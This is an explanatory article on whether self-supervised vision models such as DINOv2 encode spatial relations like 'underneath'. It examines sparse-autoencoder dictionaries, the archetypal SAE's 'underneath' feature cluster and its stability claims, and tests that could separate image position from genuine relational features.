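# Do vision models learn features for spatial relations such as "underneath"?

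## What would count as a feature for "underneath"

A spatial relation describes where one thing is relative to another, such as a cup under a table. Vision models are neural networks that turn an image into long lists of numbers, called activations, which other software uses to classify the image, outline the objects in it or estimate distances. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers encode. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) found features in one such model, DINOv2, for rabbit ears and the edges of petals. More surprisingly, they also found a group of features that they described as the spatial concept "underneath".

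"Underneath" is a relation between things, so we can't point to it in a picture as we can to an ear or a petal. DINOv2 wasn't taught the word either, since it was trained on images without text. Whether one of its features can be described as "underneath" depends on what we require of such a feature, and we need to know how the model represents an image to state that requirement precisely.

### How a vision transformer represents an image

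DINOv2 is a vision transformer, a design introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020). The network first cuts the image into square patches. If each patch is $P$ pixels wide, an image of $H \times W$ pixels yields $N = HW/P^2$ patches. DINOv2 uses 14-pixel patches, so an image 224 pixels on a side becomes a grid of 16 by 16, or 256 patches. The network then multiplies the pixel values of each patch by a learned matrix to produce a vector called the patch token, which has 768 entries in the mid-sized version of DINOv2.

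At this point a patch token doesn't encode where its patch came from, so the network adds a position embedding, a learned vector for each place in the sequence. Dosovitskiy and colleagues note that these embeddings carry no information about two-dimensional layout when training starts. The network has to learn, for example, that patch 17 lies directly below patch 1 on a 16-by-16 grid. There is also a class token, which belongs to no patch and comes to represent the whole image. The DINOv2 version most relevant here adds four spare "register" tokens, bringing the total to 261.

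The tokens then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer updates them twice:

$$z' = \mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(z)) + z, \qquad z_{\text{next}} = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z')) + z'$$

LN is a rescaling step, and the MLP is a small network that processes each token separately. MSA stands for multi-head self-attention. For each token, an attention head scores every token in the image, turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted average of vectors computed from those tokens. The heads' outputs are summed, and the "$+\,z$" means that the layer adds its output to the token's existing vector.

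Attention is the only step that moves information from one patch's token to another's. A token on a cup starts with the cup's pixels and a position. Several layers later, it may also contain information about the table above. Without attention, no patch token could encode "under".

*DINOv3* (2025) presents a successor with 16-pixel patches. This model replaces the learned position vectors with a term inside attention that depends on the relative position of two patches. Being lower than something is also a relative position, so a finding about one model may not carry over to the other.

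Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) trained DINOv2 on 142 million images without labels. The method uses two copies of the network, a student and a teacher, and the teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. In one training task, the two copies receive different crops of the same image, and the student's class token has to yield the same output as the teacher's. In the other, the student receives an image with some patches masked and has to match the teacher's output for those patches. Neither task uses captions, so if DINOv2 encodes "under", it learned this from regularities in the images.

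### Features, dictionaries and sparse autoencoders

The individual numbers among a token's 768 rarely correspond to anything a person would name. Many researchers instead work from the linear representation hypothesis, under which a token is the sum of a few feature vectors, each with its own direction in the 768-dimensional space. The space can hold far more features than it has dimensions, as long as only a few are active at a time and their directions are nearly perpendicular.

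On that hypothesis, finding the features is a problem of dictionary learning. One looks for a list of directions, the dictionary $D$, and for each activation $a$ a code $z$ made up mostly of zeros, such that

$$a \approx zD = z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + \dots + z_c d_c$$

Here $d_i$ is the $i$-th feature and $z_i$ is how strongly it is active. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns both. Its encoder computes the code as $z = \sigma(aW + b)$, where $\sigma$ sets most entries to zero. Its decoder multiplies the code by $D$. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to minimise the squared error between the rebuilt activations and the originals. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, trained an SAE on DINOv2's activations for 1.4 million images. Their dictionary has 32,000 features, with eight active per token, and accounts for more than 88 per cent of the variance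 in the activations.

A feature "fires" on a patch when its coefficient there is above zero. Plotting a feature's coefficients over the patch grid gives a heatmap of where in the image it is active. The SAE doesn't label features, so people look at the images and patches where a feature fires most strongly and choose a word for what they have in common. A label such as "underneath" is therefore a hypothesis about when the feature fires.

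### A relation has two arguments

In logic, "red" is a predicate with one argument, so whether red(cup) is true depends only on the cup. "Under" takes two arguments. In under(x, y), x is the object being located and y is the reference object. Their order matters, because under(cup, table) is true when the cup is on the floor beneath the tabletop, while under(table, cup) is true when the cup is on the table. Being lower is not enough to count as under, since a cup on the floor across the room from the table is lower than the tabletop but not under it.

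This causes trouble for the picture of a token as a sum of features. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, give the example of a duck and a capybara. Adding a duck vector to a capybara vector represents a scene with both animals, but the sum is the same whichever is perched on the other. Throwing in an "under" vector does not help, because cup + table + under comes to the same total for both arrangements. Among the remedies that they survey, the simplest passes the two items through different matrices before adding them:

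$$r = Ax + By$$

Swapping x and y now changes the result, because the cup has one vector as the lower thing and another as the upper thing.

A vision transformer has another way to represent which object is under the other, because it holds one vector per patch. If a feature fires on the patches of the cup but not on those of the table, its location shows that the cup is the lower object. Such a feature would express "this belongs to something that is under something else" without identifying the reference object. That is weaker than the full two-place relation, but it is still relational, because whether it is true of the cup depends on a second object. It is a fair standard for a feature that supplies a single number per patch.

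A feature for "underneath" should also respond to the relation regardless of which objects are involved. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) argues that a network should represent relations separately from the objects they join, so that any relation can combine with any objects. A feature that fires for cups under tables, but not for dogs under benches or boats under bridges, is better described as a detector of cups under tables.

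### Four readings of a feature that fires low in a picture

At least four conditions could make a feature tend to fire towards the bottom of things in photographs. To state them, let r(p) be the vertical position of patch p in the frame, from 0 at the top edge to 1 at the bottom, and let o(p) be the object the patch shows, if any.

In a hypothetical photograph of a kitchen wall, a short shelf hangs in the upper left. A toy car stands on the shelf and casts a small shadow sideways onto it. A mug hangs from a hook under the shelf, well within the upper half of the frame. The lower right is bare wall.

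| Reading | The feature fires on patch p when | A patch in the photograph that meets only this condition |
|---|---|---|
| Image position | r(p) is above some threshold, whatever p shows | The bare wall in the lower right corner |
| Part position | p lies in the lowest part of o(p), wherever o(p) is in the frame | A wheel of the toy car |
| Surroundings | p shows ground, a shadow or a surface that something rests on | The car's shadow on the board |
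| Relation | there is another object y such that under(o(p), y) | The rim of the hanging mug |

The mug's rim is a useful test because it belongs to something under a shelf, even though it is high in the picture, is the top of its object, and has no floor or shadow near it.

DINOv2 has features for image position. Fel and colleagues found some in their dictionary of 32,000 features that fire only along the left edge or only along the bottom, and three that are active across the whole dataset and mark whether a patch lies to the left, to the right or at the bottom. They also trained linear decoders to recover each patch's coordinates from its token, which were precise up to the eighth of the model's twelve layers, after which accuracy collapsed. By the last layers, the positional information had shrunk to a two-dimensional sheet, which could still encode roughly how far across and how far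 down a patch lies. A late-layer feature can therefore depend on a patch's height in the image even though its exact location is lost.

Part position is just as plausible. When Oquab and colleagues matched patch tokens between pairs of images, they found that the wing of an aeroplane matched the wing of a bird. Tokens that line up parts across such different objects could well line up undersides too, and a feature for undersides would fire on birds, zebras and aeroplanes alike. (The reading has two versions, which separate when a car lies on its roof: "lowest in the picture" then picks out the roof, and "the part that is normally lowest" picks out the wheels.)

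The position of a part is in a sense a relation, since a belly is under a back. But the arrangement of belly and back hardly varies, so a detector for the look of bellies would give the same output as a detector for the relation, without comparing the belly with anything. The relational condition requires a second object because only then can the arrangement change while the objects stay the same.

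The *Archetypal SAE* dictionary contains a feature that fires on the shadows of dogs. Fel and colleagues suggest that the model may use it to estimate depth. Because shadows usually fall at the feet of whatever casts them, someone browsing heatmaps could easily mistake such a feature for one that represents "the space under an animal".

Of the four readings, only the relational one requires the coefficient on one patch to depend on what other patches show. DINOv2 has features with this dependence. For many object classes in the ImageNet photo collection, Fel and colleagues found what they call "Elsewhere" features. The one for rabbits fires on patches around the rabbit but not on the rabbit itself. Removing the rabbit from the image makes the feature stop firing, so it is not just a background detector. The feature roughly marks patches that are not the rabbit in pictures that contain one.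 This is only a thin relation, because it holds for patches above the rabbit as well as below. A feature for "underneath" would also need to depend on vertical order.

"Elsewhere" features also show why a heatmap is not enough to distinguish between the readings. In a blog post on the same work, Fel and colleagues warn that the regions where a feature is most active need not be the regions that cause it to be active, particularly in transformers, where information travels far between tokens. A heatmap that highlights a zebra's belly looks the same whether the cause is the belly or the grass several patches below it. Ordinary photographs add to the problem because the conditions tend to occur together. In a typical photo of a cat under a table, a patch at the cat's feet is near the bottom of the frame, shows the lowest part of the animal along with some shaded floor, and lies beneath the tabletop.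 Under all four readings, the feature should fire there. Separating the readings requires images in which someone has varied the conditions independently, and even then the answer may be a mixture, since a learned feature need not follow a single rule.

### Present, carried by one feature, used

Even if the relational reading were correct, it would still matter which of three claims the evidence supported, because writers often conflate them.

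The weakest claim is that the information is present, meaning that someone with access to the activations could work out from them what is under what. Depth is a good parallel, because DINOv2's activations plainly contain information about it even though the model was not trained on depth. Oquab and colleagues froze DINOv2 and fitted a single linear layer to predict distances from its tokens. On indoor scenes from the NYUd dataset, the largest model's error (lower is better) was 0.344, against 0.541 for OpenCLIP, which was trained on images paired with captions.

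Even if a model represents "underneath", it may not do so with a single feature. Fel and colleagues found that the features most relevant to predicting depth fall into three main families, which respond to converging perspective lines, shadows and changes in texture, along with features of mixed sensitivity. Depth is therefore spread over many directions in DINOv2, even though it is easy to read out, and "under" could be too. The relation could even be present with no feature of its own. If a network stored arrangements in the form $Ax + By$, the analysis by Wattenberg and Viégas implies that an SAE would tend to find separate features for "cup as the lower thing" and "cup as the upper thing", and likewise for tables, but none for "under" itself. A single feature for the relation would need a coefficient that tracks it across objects and positions in the frame, which is what the label "underneath"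 suggests to most readers.

The remaining claim is that the model uses the information. Changing a direction may have little effect even if the direction predicts something well. Wattenberg and Viégas call this a predict/control discrepancy and cite several studies that found it. In their example, one layer of a language model copies information about each word, in altered form, onto the next word. A probe, a small classifier fitted to the activations, might detect the copy. If the rest of the network relies mainly on the original, deleting the copy will change little, even if the probe was accurate.

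The later layers of a model like DINOv2 might use a feature, or the feature might be used only by a task-specific layer that someone has trained on top of the model. *Into the Rabbit Hull* scores a feature's importance to the task layer by multiplying the feature's average activation by the weight that layer gives it. By that measure, the fifty most important features for outlining objects all activate along object borders. We learn a good deal from this about how the outlining layer works, but not whether DINOv2 itself relies on those features to compute anything. Testing that requires changing the activations inside the model and measuring what happens to its output.

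## The "underneath" cluster found in DINOv2

Fel and colleagues wanted to solve the problem that two SAEs trained on the same activations often learn different dictionaries. They developed the relaxed archetypal SAE (RA-SAE), whose features have to lie close to real activations. They were not looking for spatial relations. The word "underneath" appears once in the paper's main text, in a short passage on what DINOv2's features look like, and an appendix adds a description and a picture. The paper was published at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in July 2025, and its abstract mentions "semantically meaningful concepts" but no spatial ones.

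The cluster is therefore a by-product, and how far we can trust it depends partly on the method that produced it.

### Why two training runs disagree

An SAE starts training with random numbers in its encoder and decoder, and a setting called the seed determines which ones. Fel and colleagues ran each method four times on the same activations and changed only the seed. To compare two of the resulting dictionaries, they looked for the best one-to-one pairing of features, because the order in which an SAE lists its features means nothing. If every feature has length one, the score is

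$$\text{Stability}(D, D') = \max_{\pi,\,s}\ \frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{c} s_i\,\big(d_i \cdot d'_{\pi(i)}\big)$$

Here $c$ is the number of features, and $\pi$ pairs feature $i$ of one dictionary with feature $\pi(i)$ of the other. The sign $s_i$ is 1 or −1, so a feature can be paired with the reverse of another. The product $d_i \cdot d'_{\pi(i)}$ is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. A score of 1 means every feature has an exact match in the other run, and a score near 0 means the runs share almost no features.

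Most of the paper uses the TopK SAE for comparison, which keeps the few largest coefficients for each token and sets the rest to zero. On DINOv2 it scored about 0.5. Fel and colleagues take this to mean, as a first approximation, that half the features survive a rerun and the other half are new. This doesn't follow from an average, which would also be 0.5 if every feature came back rotated by 60 degrees. In the one concrete case they give, the second most important feature for rabbits in one run had a cosine of 0.58 with its closest match in another. Changing 5 or 10 per cent of the data had a similar effect to changing the seed.

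They also suggest a reason. At each training step, the features move in the direction

$$Z^\top A - Z^\top Z D$$

where $A$ holds the activations and $Z$ the codes, with one row per token. The first term draws each feature towards the tokens on which it fires. The second subtracts what the dictionary already rebuilds for those tokens, so the path of one feature depends on where all the others are, and they all begin in random places. *Aligned Training* (2026), by Michał Brzozowski and Neo Christopher Chung, adds two further causes. Enlarging a feature's encoder weights and shrinking its decoder direction by the same factor leaves the output unchanged, and the encoder and decoder are separate matrices that can rotate relative to each other.

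*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that features from SAEs on language models could have plausible explanations and still not reappear under another seed, and that longer training did not remove this instability. If an ordinary SAE had found the "underneath" features, nobody could assume that a second run would find them again.

### How RA-SAE builds its features

An ordinary SAE can place a feature anywhere in the 768-dimensional space. RA-SAE keeps each one in or near the convex hull of the activations, which is the set of all weighted averages of them, with weights that are never negative and sum to one. The idea comes from archetypal analysis, a statistical method from 1994 that describes data as mixtures of extreme cases. Taking averages over every patch token in ImageNet would require one weight per feature for each of some 250 million tokens, so Fel and colleagues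 work with a smaller set of points:

1. They run k-means, an algorithm that sorts the tokens into groups of similar ones and represents each group by its average, called a centroid. This gives 32,000 centroids, which form the rows of a matrix $C$. They compared k-means with four other ways of choosing the points, and it worked best.
2. They give each feature a row of weights, one per centroid. Together these rows form the matrix $W$. At every training step the program sets negative weights to zero and divides each row by its sum, which makes $W$ "row-stochastic". The rows of $WC$ are then weighted averages of centroids.
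3. Centroids are averages themselves, so they lie inside the hull and miss its corners. To make up for this, each feature also gets a small free shift, a row of the matrix $\Lambda$, and the program shortens any shift longer than a limit $\delta$.
4. The dictionary is the sum of the two parts:

$$D = WC + \Lambda$$

Training adjusts $W$, $\Lambda$ and the encoder, while $C$ stays fixed. The documentation page for the Kempner Institute's *Archetypal Sparse Autoencoders (TopK & Jump)* software also describes a learned multiplier, on by default, that stretches features beyond the hull. This changes a feature's length but not its direction.

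Such a dictionary could contain something as abstract as "underneath" by averaging centroids. Suppose three centroids are averages of tokens from the undersides of birds, zebras and aeroplanes. A feature that weights them 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 would keep what they have in common and weaken what is specific to any one of them. The feature would also encode any other property they share, such as a tendency for the patches behind all three centroids to lie low in the frame.

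### What the measurements on DINOv2 show

Fel and colleagues compared several methods on DINOv2 using dictionaries of 2,000 features. Convex NMF (last column) is an older method that also builds features as weighted averages of data.

| Measure | TopK SAE | RA-SAE | Convex NMF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 89.5% | 89.3% | 55.5% |
| Stability | 0.542 | 0.927 | 0.933 |
| Distance from real activations | 0.551 | 0.060 | 0.087 |
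| Coherence | 0.728 | 0.973 | 0.999 |
| Stable rank | 141.6 | 5.89 | 6.65 |
| Effective rank | 372 | 310 | 289 |

As intended, RA-SAE reconstructs the activations about as well as the TopK SAE and is as stable as the older method.

The third measure is one minus the average cosine similarity between each feature and its closest real activation. A value of 0.060 means that RA-SAE features have, on average, a cosine of 0.94 with their closest patch token. This keeps the features close to activations that DINOv2 produces, but it is a drawback when looking for a feature for a relation. A token from a zebra's belly carries information about the animal, the body part, the position in the frame and perhaps the grass below, and a feature that nearly coincides with that token will carry the same mixture.

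Coherence is the largest cosine between any two features in the same dictionary:

$$\text{Coherence} = \max_{i \neq j} |d_i \cdot d_j|$$

The RA-SAE dictionary has a coherence of 0.973, meaning its two closest features are about 13 degrees apart, compared with 43 degrees for the TopK SAE. Fel and colleagues consider low coherence desirable because near-duplicate features waste space, so RA-SAE does worse than the TopK SAE on this measure.

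Stable rank measures how evenly a dictionary spreads over the available directions. If $\sigma_1 \geq \sigma_2 \geq \dots$ are the singular values of $D$, which give the strength of the dictionary along each of a set of perpendicular axes, then

$$\text{Stable rank} = \frac{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + \dots}{\sigma_1^2}$$

Stable rank equals 1 if all features point the same way, and 768 if they fill the space evenly. Its reciprocal is the share of the total that lies along the strongest axis, which is 17 per cent for RA-SAE and 0.7 per cent for the TopK SAE. Effective rank uses all the singular values instead of comparing the total with the largest, and it is much closer for the two methods, at 310 for RA-SAE and 372 for the TopK SAE. The RA-SAE dictionary thus has one very strong axis and a long tail of weaker ones, so calling it "low-rank" without qualification would be misleading.

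### How Fel and colleagues describe the cluster

In their results section, Fel and colleagues write that the dictionary "forms clear clusters" of related features, including fine-grained animal faces and "spatial concepts such as 'underneath'". Their appendix shows three clusters with four example features each. One is for hand positions, such as hands in pockets or a hand on someone's shoulder, another is for ears, eyebrows and cheeks in animals, and the third is for "underneath".

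Fel, Lubana and colleagues describe what seems to be the same finding in different words in an earlier post, *Archetypal SAEs* (March 2025).

| Where | Wording | What the words describe, taken literally |
|---|---|---|
| Paper, results | "underneath" | A relation between two things |
| Paper, appendix | "under" features that link birds, zebras, felines and airplanes, "while highlighting the lower regions of objects" | Parts of single objects |
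| Post, text | "bottom of", "left of" and "right of", together called spatial-relational | A part for the first, relations for the other two |
| Post, captions | "bottom of" in one picture; "under" features "focusing on lower regions" in another | Parts of single objects |

Fel and colleagues don't state whether the two pictures in the post show the same cluster. They write that "bottom of" features "may contribute" to the model's ability to match objects across images, and that the clusters for left and right suggest a broader representation of spatial relationships, "warranting further investigation".

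### "Bottom of" and "underneath" are different claims

The paper's appendix describes these features as active on the lower regions of objects, which fits the label "bottom of" rather than "underneath". The two labels predict activity in different places. In a picture of a zebra, a "bottom of" feature would be active on the belly and hooves, and an "underneath" feature on whatever is below the animal, usually grass.

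If the features encoded a spatial relation by marking the lower of two objects, they should not activate anywhere on a zebra on open grassland, because the zebra isn't under anything in the picture. They could instead mark the upper object, at the edge where it meets whatever is below, but for a zebra on grass this would look just like a feature for bellies. An airplane photographed in flight would distinguish these two explanations, since it has an underside but only sky beneath it. Fel and colleagues list airplanes among the examples but don't specify whether they are flying or parked.

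Unlike "left of" and "right of", "bottom of" describes only part of an object or part of the picture. A cup can be left of a plate, for example, but it can't be "bottom of" a table. The proposed explanation based on object matching, though a guess, also suggests that the model represents position within an object. To match the underside of a bird with the underside of an aeroplane, a model has to register which part of the object a patch shows, and it doesn't need a second object to do that.

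It also matters whether each feature covers many kinds of object or only one, and the published description fits both possibilities. The appendix describes the cluster as a whole as linking birds, zebras, felines and airplanes, and the figure shows four features. If one feature fires for birds, another for zebras and so on, then DINOv2 has a set of object-specific features that point in similar directions, and no single feature stands for "under" or even for "bottom of". A network that stored each object together with its role would produce features like these. If each of the four features fires for all these kinds of object, the case for an abstract feature is much stronger.

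### How the clusters were drawn, and from which dictionary

Fel and colleagues do not describe how they formed the clusters. Their remark that the dictionary "forms clear clusters" suggests that they grouped features with similar directions. Another common approach is to group features that fire on the same images, which would give the clusters a different meaning. For example, a feature for zebra bellies and one for aeroplane bellies might point in nearly the same direction but rarely fire together, because zebras and aeroplanes rarely appear in the same photograph. Fel and colleagues also do not report how many clusters they found, how large the clusters are or how they chose the three they show. The figure includes only twelve of the thousands of features.

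The better-supported figure for the size of the dictionary is 16,000 features. Fel and colleagues give that number in a figure caption in the paper and again in the appendix that describes the clusters. In the post, they write that they trained RA-SAE with 32,000 concepts, but a later caption gives 16,000. They may have confused the dictionary size with the number of centroids in the paper, which is 32,000. It is also slightly uncertain which model they used, because the main text names RA-SAE but the appendix calls it an "Archetypal SAE", the name of the version without the free shift.

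The stability of 0.927 was measured on the dictionary in the table of measurements, which had 2,000 features. By either count, the dictionary that contains the cluster is much larger.

### What the stability score covers

Even for the dictionary in the table, the score is an average over all features, so a cluster the size of the one in the figure could disappear from one run to the next without noticeably changing it. If twenty of the 2,000 features had no counterpart in the second run and the other 1,980 matched at 0.936, the average would still be 0.927. Fel and colleagues write in the post that the features they found were "notably stable across different training runs", but they give no separate score for the spatial features.

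A more basic problem with the number is that two runs using the same centroids have identical dictionaries before training starts. In the published code, $W$ starts as the identity matrix and $\Lambda$ as zero, so each feature begins as the corresponding centroid. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, argue that this shared start, and not the restriction to the hull, accounts for the agreement after training.

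They tested the claim with the example notebook released with RA-SAE, which uses DINOv2 tokens from rabbit images. They measured the distance between dictionaries as one minus the average cosine similarity of their features after the best pairing, so lower means more stable. An ordinary TopK SAE with random starts scored 0.433, and the archetypal SAE scored 0.243. When they started the ordinary SAE from the centroids, without the archetypal restriction, the distance fell to 0.068. Switching off the restriction inside the archetypal SAE gave the same figure, as expected, because the two programs then do the same computation. The restriction had therefore made the dictionaries less alike. It also slightly lowered the share of variance explained, from 0.570 to 0.542.

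Brzozowski and Chung also trained archetypal SAEs from different random starts on activations from the small language model Pythia-160m. On a slightly looser distance measure, two archetypal runs were still 0.35 apart after 50 million tokens, while two ordinary runs had come within 0.17 of each other. This is the most direct test of whether the restriction makes separate runs converge, but they did not run it on DINOv2. Their vision result, which covers one class of images and one group of settings, shows that a shared start is enough to produce stable dictionaries on those images. Whether the restriction helps on all of ImageNet, with 16,000 features, remains untested.

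The theory in the original paper doesn't settle the matter either. Fel and colleagues prove a bound on how far apart two archetypal dictionaries can be. For two runs on the same activations $A$, it reduces to

$$\lVert D - D' \rVert_F \leq 2\sqrt{c}\,\lVert A \rVert_F$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. But each dictionary on its own can be no larger than $\sqrt{c}\,\lVert A \rVert_F$, so the inequality holds for any two of them, including two that average entirely different tokens. It limits how far features can stray from the data and doesn't force two runs to agree.

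If the features in the "underneath" cluster started from the same centroids in every run, finding them again in a rerun mainly shows that training left them roughly where they were. The stability score is therefore not independent evidence that the cluster reflects a real grouping in DINOv2's activations. The cluster could still reflect one, because the centroids are averages of real tokens.

### The case that the structure is real

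Fel and colleagues have other evidence that RA-SAE recovers structure that is really in the model. Their plausibility benchmark uses the last layer of an image classifier, which holds one direction $v_i$ for each class. A good dictionary ought to contain a feature close to each of them:

$$\text{Plausibility} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \max_j\ \langle v_i, d_j \rangle$$

with $m$ the number of classes. With 32,000 features and $\delta = 1$, RA-SAE scored 0.558 on the network ConvNeXt, against 0.168 for the TopK SAE. On ResNet the scores were 0.621 and 0.313, and on a vision transformer trained for classification 0.501 and 0.294. The advantage isn't universal, since with only 512 features the same version of RA-SAE fell below the TopK SAE on ConvNeXt. DINOv2 does not appear in this benchmark at all.

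The other test, soft identifiability, does show a gap between RA-SAE and the TopK SAE. The researchers generated pictures of objects such as gems, birds and playing cards, and pasted four different objects into each image. They made twelve sets of images, each with between 9 and 20 kinds of object. For each set they averaged the model's activations over each image, trained a dictionary with exactly as many features as there were kinds, and checked whether some feature, with a suitable threshold, was active when a given object was present and inactive otherwise. On DINOv2, RA-SAE was right 94.5 per cent of the time and the TopK SAE 81.4 per cent. The gap is larger than it looks because, with four objects per image, a feature that never fires is right 56 per cent of the time in a set of nine kinds and 80 per cent in a set of twenty.

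This is good evidence that RA-SAE can separate objects that an ordinary SAE mixes up. Fel and colleagues also show a finer division of rabbits into ears, faces and paws on natural images, which is consistent with this. But a dictionary could score perfectly on both benchmarks without containing a feature for any spatial relation. The class directions in the first benchmark concern what an image shows, not how it is arranged, and the second gives an image the same labels whether the ruby is above the emerald or below it.

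### Would clusters have appeared anyway?

One dominant axis and some nearly parallel features are weak evidence that a dictionary's features form clusters. Coherence depends only on the closest pair among about two million, so it doesn't show whether the other features fall into groups. Stable rank reflects the strongest axis, and a component shared by every feature would make it low without sorting the features into groups.

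The mean activation is a likely candidate for such a component. Brzozowski and Chung found that the centroids of DINOv2's tokens have an average cosine of 0.298 with one another, which drops to about zero once the mean is subtracted. They compare the centroids to stars in a distant galaxy, which all lie in nearly the same direction from Earth, however far apart they are. Fel and colleagues write that they standardised the activations, which would have removed the mean, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public notebook or software. If the mean was still present in the runs behind the table, it would make all features look more alike and the two dictionaries look more similar than they were, but it would not explain why undersides in particular ended up together.

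The use of k-means is a better reason to expect clusters. ImageNet contains many photographs of animals, so k-means probably places many centroids among tokens that differ only slightly, and features that start at neighbouring centroids may well stay close together. Most clustering algorithms will also return clusters from data that has no clear gaps. It is therefore unsurprising that RA-SAE's features form groups and that someone who looked through them found a few worth naming.

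The cluster would be informative if a feature for a zebra's belly lay closer to features for the undersides of birds and aeroplanes than to other zebra features, which would be its expected neighbours. Something these patches share would then outweigh the kind of object, and DINOv2 must have learned to encode it. The shared property could be the part's position on the object, its surroundings, or its position in the image, since photographers tend to centre their subjects, which puts most undersides in the lower half of the picture.

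The companion clusters make the last of these more likely. Bellies look alike in some ways, with legs, shadow and an edge against the ground, but the left side of an animal has no typical look because it may be the head or the tail, depending on which way the animal faces. A cluster for "left of" would have to depend on layout within the object or the frame. The three directions in the post match those of the dataset-wide position features in *Into the Rabbit Hull*. Those features come from a separate SAE, so the match proves nothing about the earlier cluster, but it does make image position the first explanation to rule out. One test would be to estimate the part of each feature that encodes position, subtract it and cluster again. Fel and colleagues don't describe doing this.

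## Evidence from other feature dictionaries

Five studies that decompose vision models offer evidence about what the "underneath" features might encode. Most of this evidence is indirect because none of the studies was designed to examine relations between objects. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel and colleagues came close to the missing test when they subtracted position from DINOv2's patch tokens, but they didn't subtract it from the model's features.

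### Subtracting position from the activations

For each layer of DINOv2, Fel and colleagues used the tokens of one million ImageNet images to compute a position vector for each of the 256 places in the patch grid. They did this in two ways, first by averaging all the tokens at each place, and then by training a linear classifier to predict which place a token came from and taking its weights. The two methods gave closely matching results. For the rest of their analysis they used the classifier weights, which form a matrix $P$ with 256 rows and 768 columns.

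In the early layers, the rows of $P$ spread over many dimensions. Fel and colleagues compare this code to place cells, neurons that each fire when an animal is at one location. By the last layers, only the two-dimensional sheet described earlier is left.

To remove position from a token $a$, they projected it onto the directions perpendicular to this subspace. If the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the rows of $P$, then

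$$a_\perp = a - aQQ^\top$$

In the last layers, where $Q$ needs only about two columns, this leaves about 766 of the 768 dimensions untouched. When Fel and colleagues then coloured the patches of a rabbit photograph by the three main directions in which its tokens varied, the colours still changed smoothly and followed the rabbit's outline. Position had matched roughly the third to fifth components, so it was never the largest source of variation within an image.

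The result shows that the smooth layout of DINOv2's tokens does not come from coordinates alone. But Fel and colleagues checked this by eye on an example image, and they looked at tokens rather than features. They don't describe running the SAE on the stripped tokens to see which features stop firing.

The results of such a rerun would need careful interpretation, because subtracting $P$ may remove some information about the surroundings along with the position. Photographs tend to have sky at the top and ground at the bottom, so a classifier that predicts a token's row can use grass as a clue. The subtraction may also leave some position information in other directions, where a second classifier trained on the stripped tokens could find it. A feature for bellies should mostly survive the subtraction, though it might weaken, since most bellies lie in the lower half of the frame.

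A simpler check is to look at a feature's footprint, Fel and colleagues' term for its average coefficient at each position in the grid over 1.4 million images. They measured how evenly each footprint spreads and found that most features have no strong preference for a position. If an "underneath" feature had a flat footprint, it could not be tracking image position alone. A bottom-heavy footprint would be little help in deciding, because the way photographers frame scenes would also give one to a feature that tracks the spatial relation.

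Fel and colleagues also found pairs of features in the dictionary that point in nearly opposite directions, such as "left vs right". SAE coefficients can't be negative, so a dictionary needs two features to cover both ends of one axis. If "bottom of" is one end of a vertical axis, there should be a "top of" feature pointing the other way. The descriptions of the earlier clusters mention "left of" and "right of" but not "top of", so that feature would be worth looking for.

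### Features that depend on another part of the image

Fel and colleagues found the "Elsewhere" features by training a linear ImageNet classifier on top of DINOv2 and ranking the features by their importance to each class. For several classes, including rabbit, fox and cat, one of the three most important features fired almost everywhere except on the animal, a pattern that image position cannot explain.

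To find out what made these features fire, they used RISE, a method that hides random portions of an image and records how the output changes. They ran the model and the SAE 8,000 times for each explanation. If $m$ is a random mask and $f(x \odot m)$ is the feature's activation on the masked image, the score of pixel $i$ is

$$\Gamma_i = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x \odot m) \mid m_i = 1\big]$$

The score for pixel $i$ is the average activation over the masks that left that pixel visible. The highest-scoring pixels were on the animal, where the feature doesn't fire, so the feature's activation on a patch of grass depends on a rabbit several patches away.

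In their blog post, Fel and colleagues call this "a relational property", which is fair only in the thin sense described earlier, which doesn't include vertical order. RISE hides the rabbit without moving it, so it tests whether the rabbit's presence matters but not whether its location does. The published evidence also consists of examples from three classes, with no score across the dictionary.

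A simpler explanation is that the network copies information about the whole image onto background patches. *Beyond Semantics* (Ro, Choi and Kim, 2026) reviews earlier work on "outlier" tokens, which have unusually large norms. These tend to appear on patches with little content of their own, such as plain background, and they carry information about the whole image and less local detail. The DINOv2 version that Fel and colleagues studied has register tokens for global information, but its ordinary patches may still carry some of it.

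Fel and colleagues suggest why it would be useful for a model to store evidence for "rabbit" on the grass around the animal. Their classifier reads the average of all patch tokens together with the class token, so this evidence counts too, and it remains available if something partly hides the animal. A simple next step would be to compare an "Elsewhere" feature's coefficients above and below the animal. A consistent difference would be a first sign that the feature encodes vertical order.

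### How much context a feature uses

Ro and colleagues measured how features in CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, respond to a small change of context. They wanted to separate features by information scope, their term for whether a feature relies on local detail or draws on the whole image.

On a 16-by-16 patch grid, the method works as follows:

1. Resize the image to 17 by 17 patches and cut out two 16-by-16 windows, one from the top left and one from the bottom right.
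2. Keep the 15-by-15 block of patches that both windows contain. The pixels in these patches are identical, but their positions in the frame differ by one patch in each direction, and so does the strip of context at the edges.
3. Record the feature's coefficients on the shared patches in each window, and scale each map so that it sums to one.
4. Compute the earth mover's distance (EMD) between the two maps, which is the least movement needed to turn one into the other.

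The Contextual Dependency Score averages this distance over the five images that activate the feature most and divides it by the diagonal of the shared grid:

$$\text{CDS}_j = \frac{1}{5 \cdot 15\sqrt{2}} \sum_{m=1}^{5} \text{EMD}\big(M^{(m)}_{j,1}, M^{(m)}_{j,2}\big)$$

In all three CLIP models that Ro and colleagues analysed, most features had low scores, with separate peaks at higher values. They treat the low-scoring features as local and the high-scoring ones as global. They removed one group or the other and tested the models on classification, segmentation and depth estimation. They report that the local features mainly carry fine spatial cues and the global features mainly carry overall scene structure.

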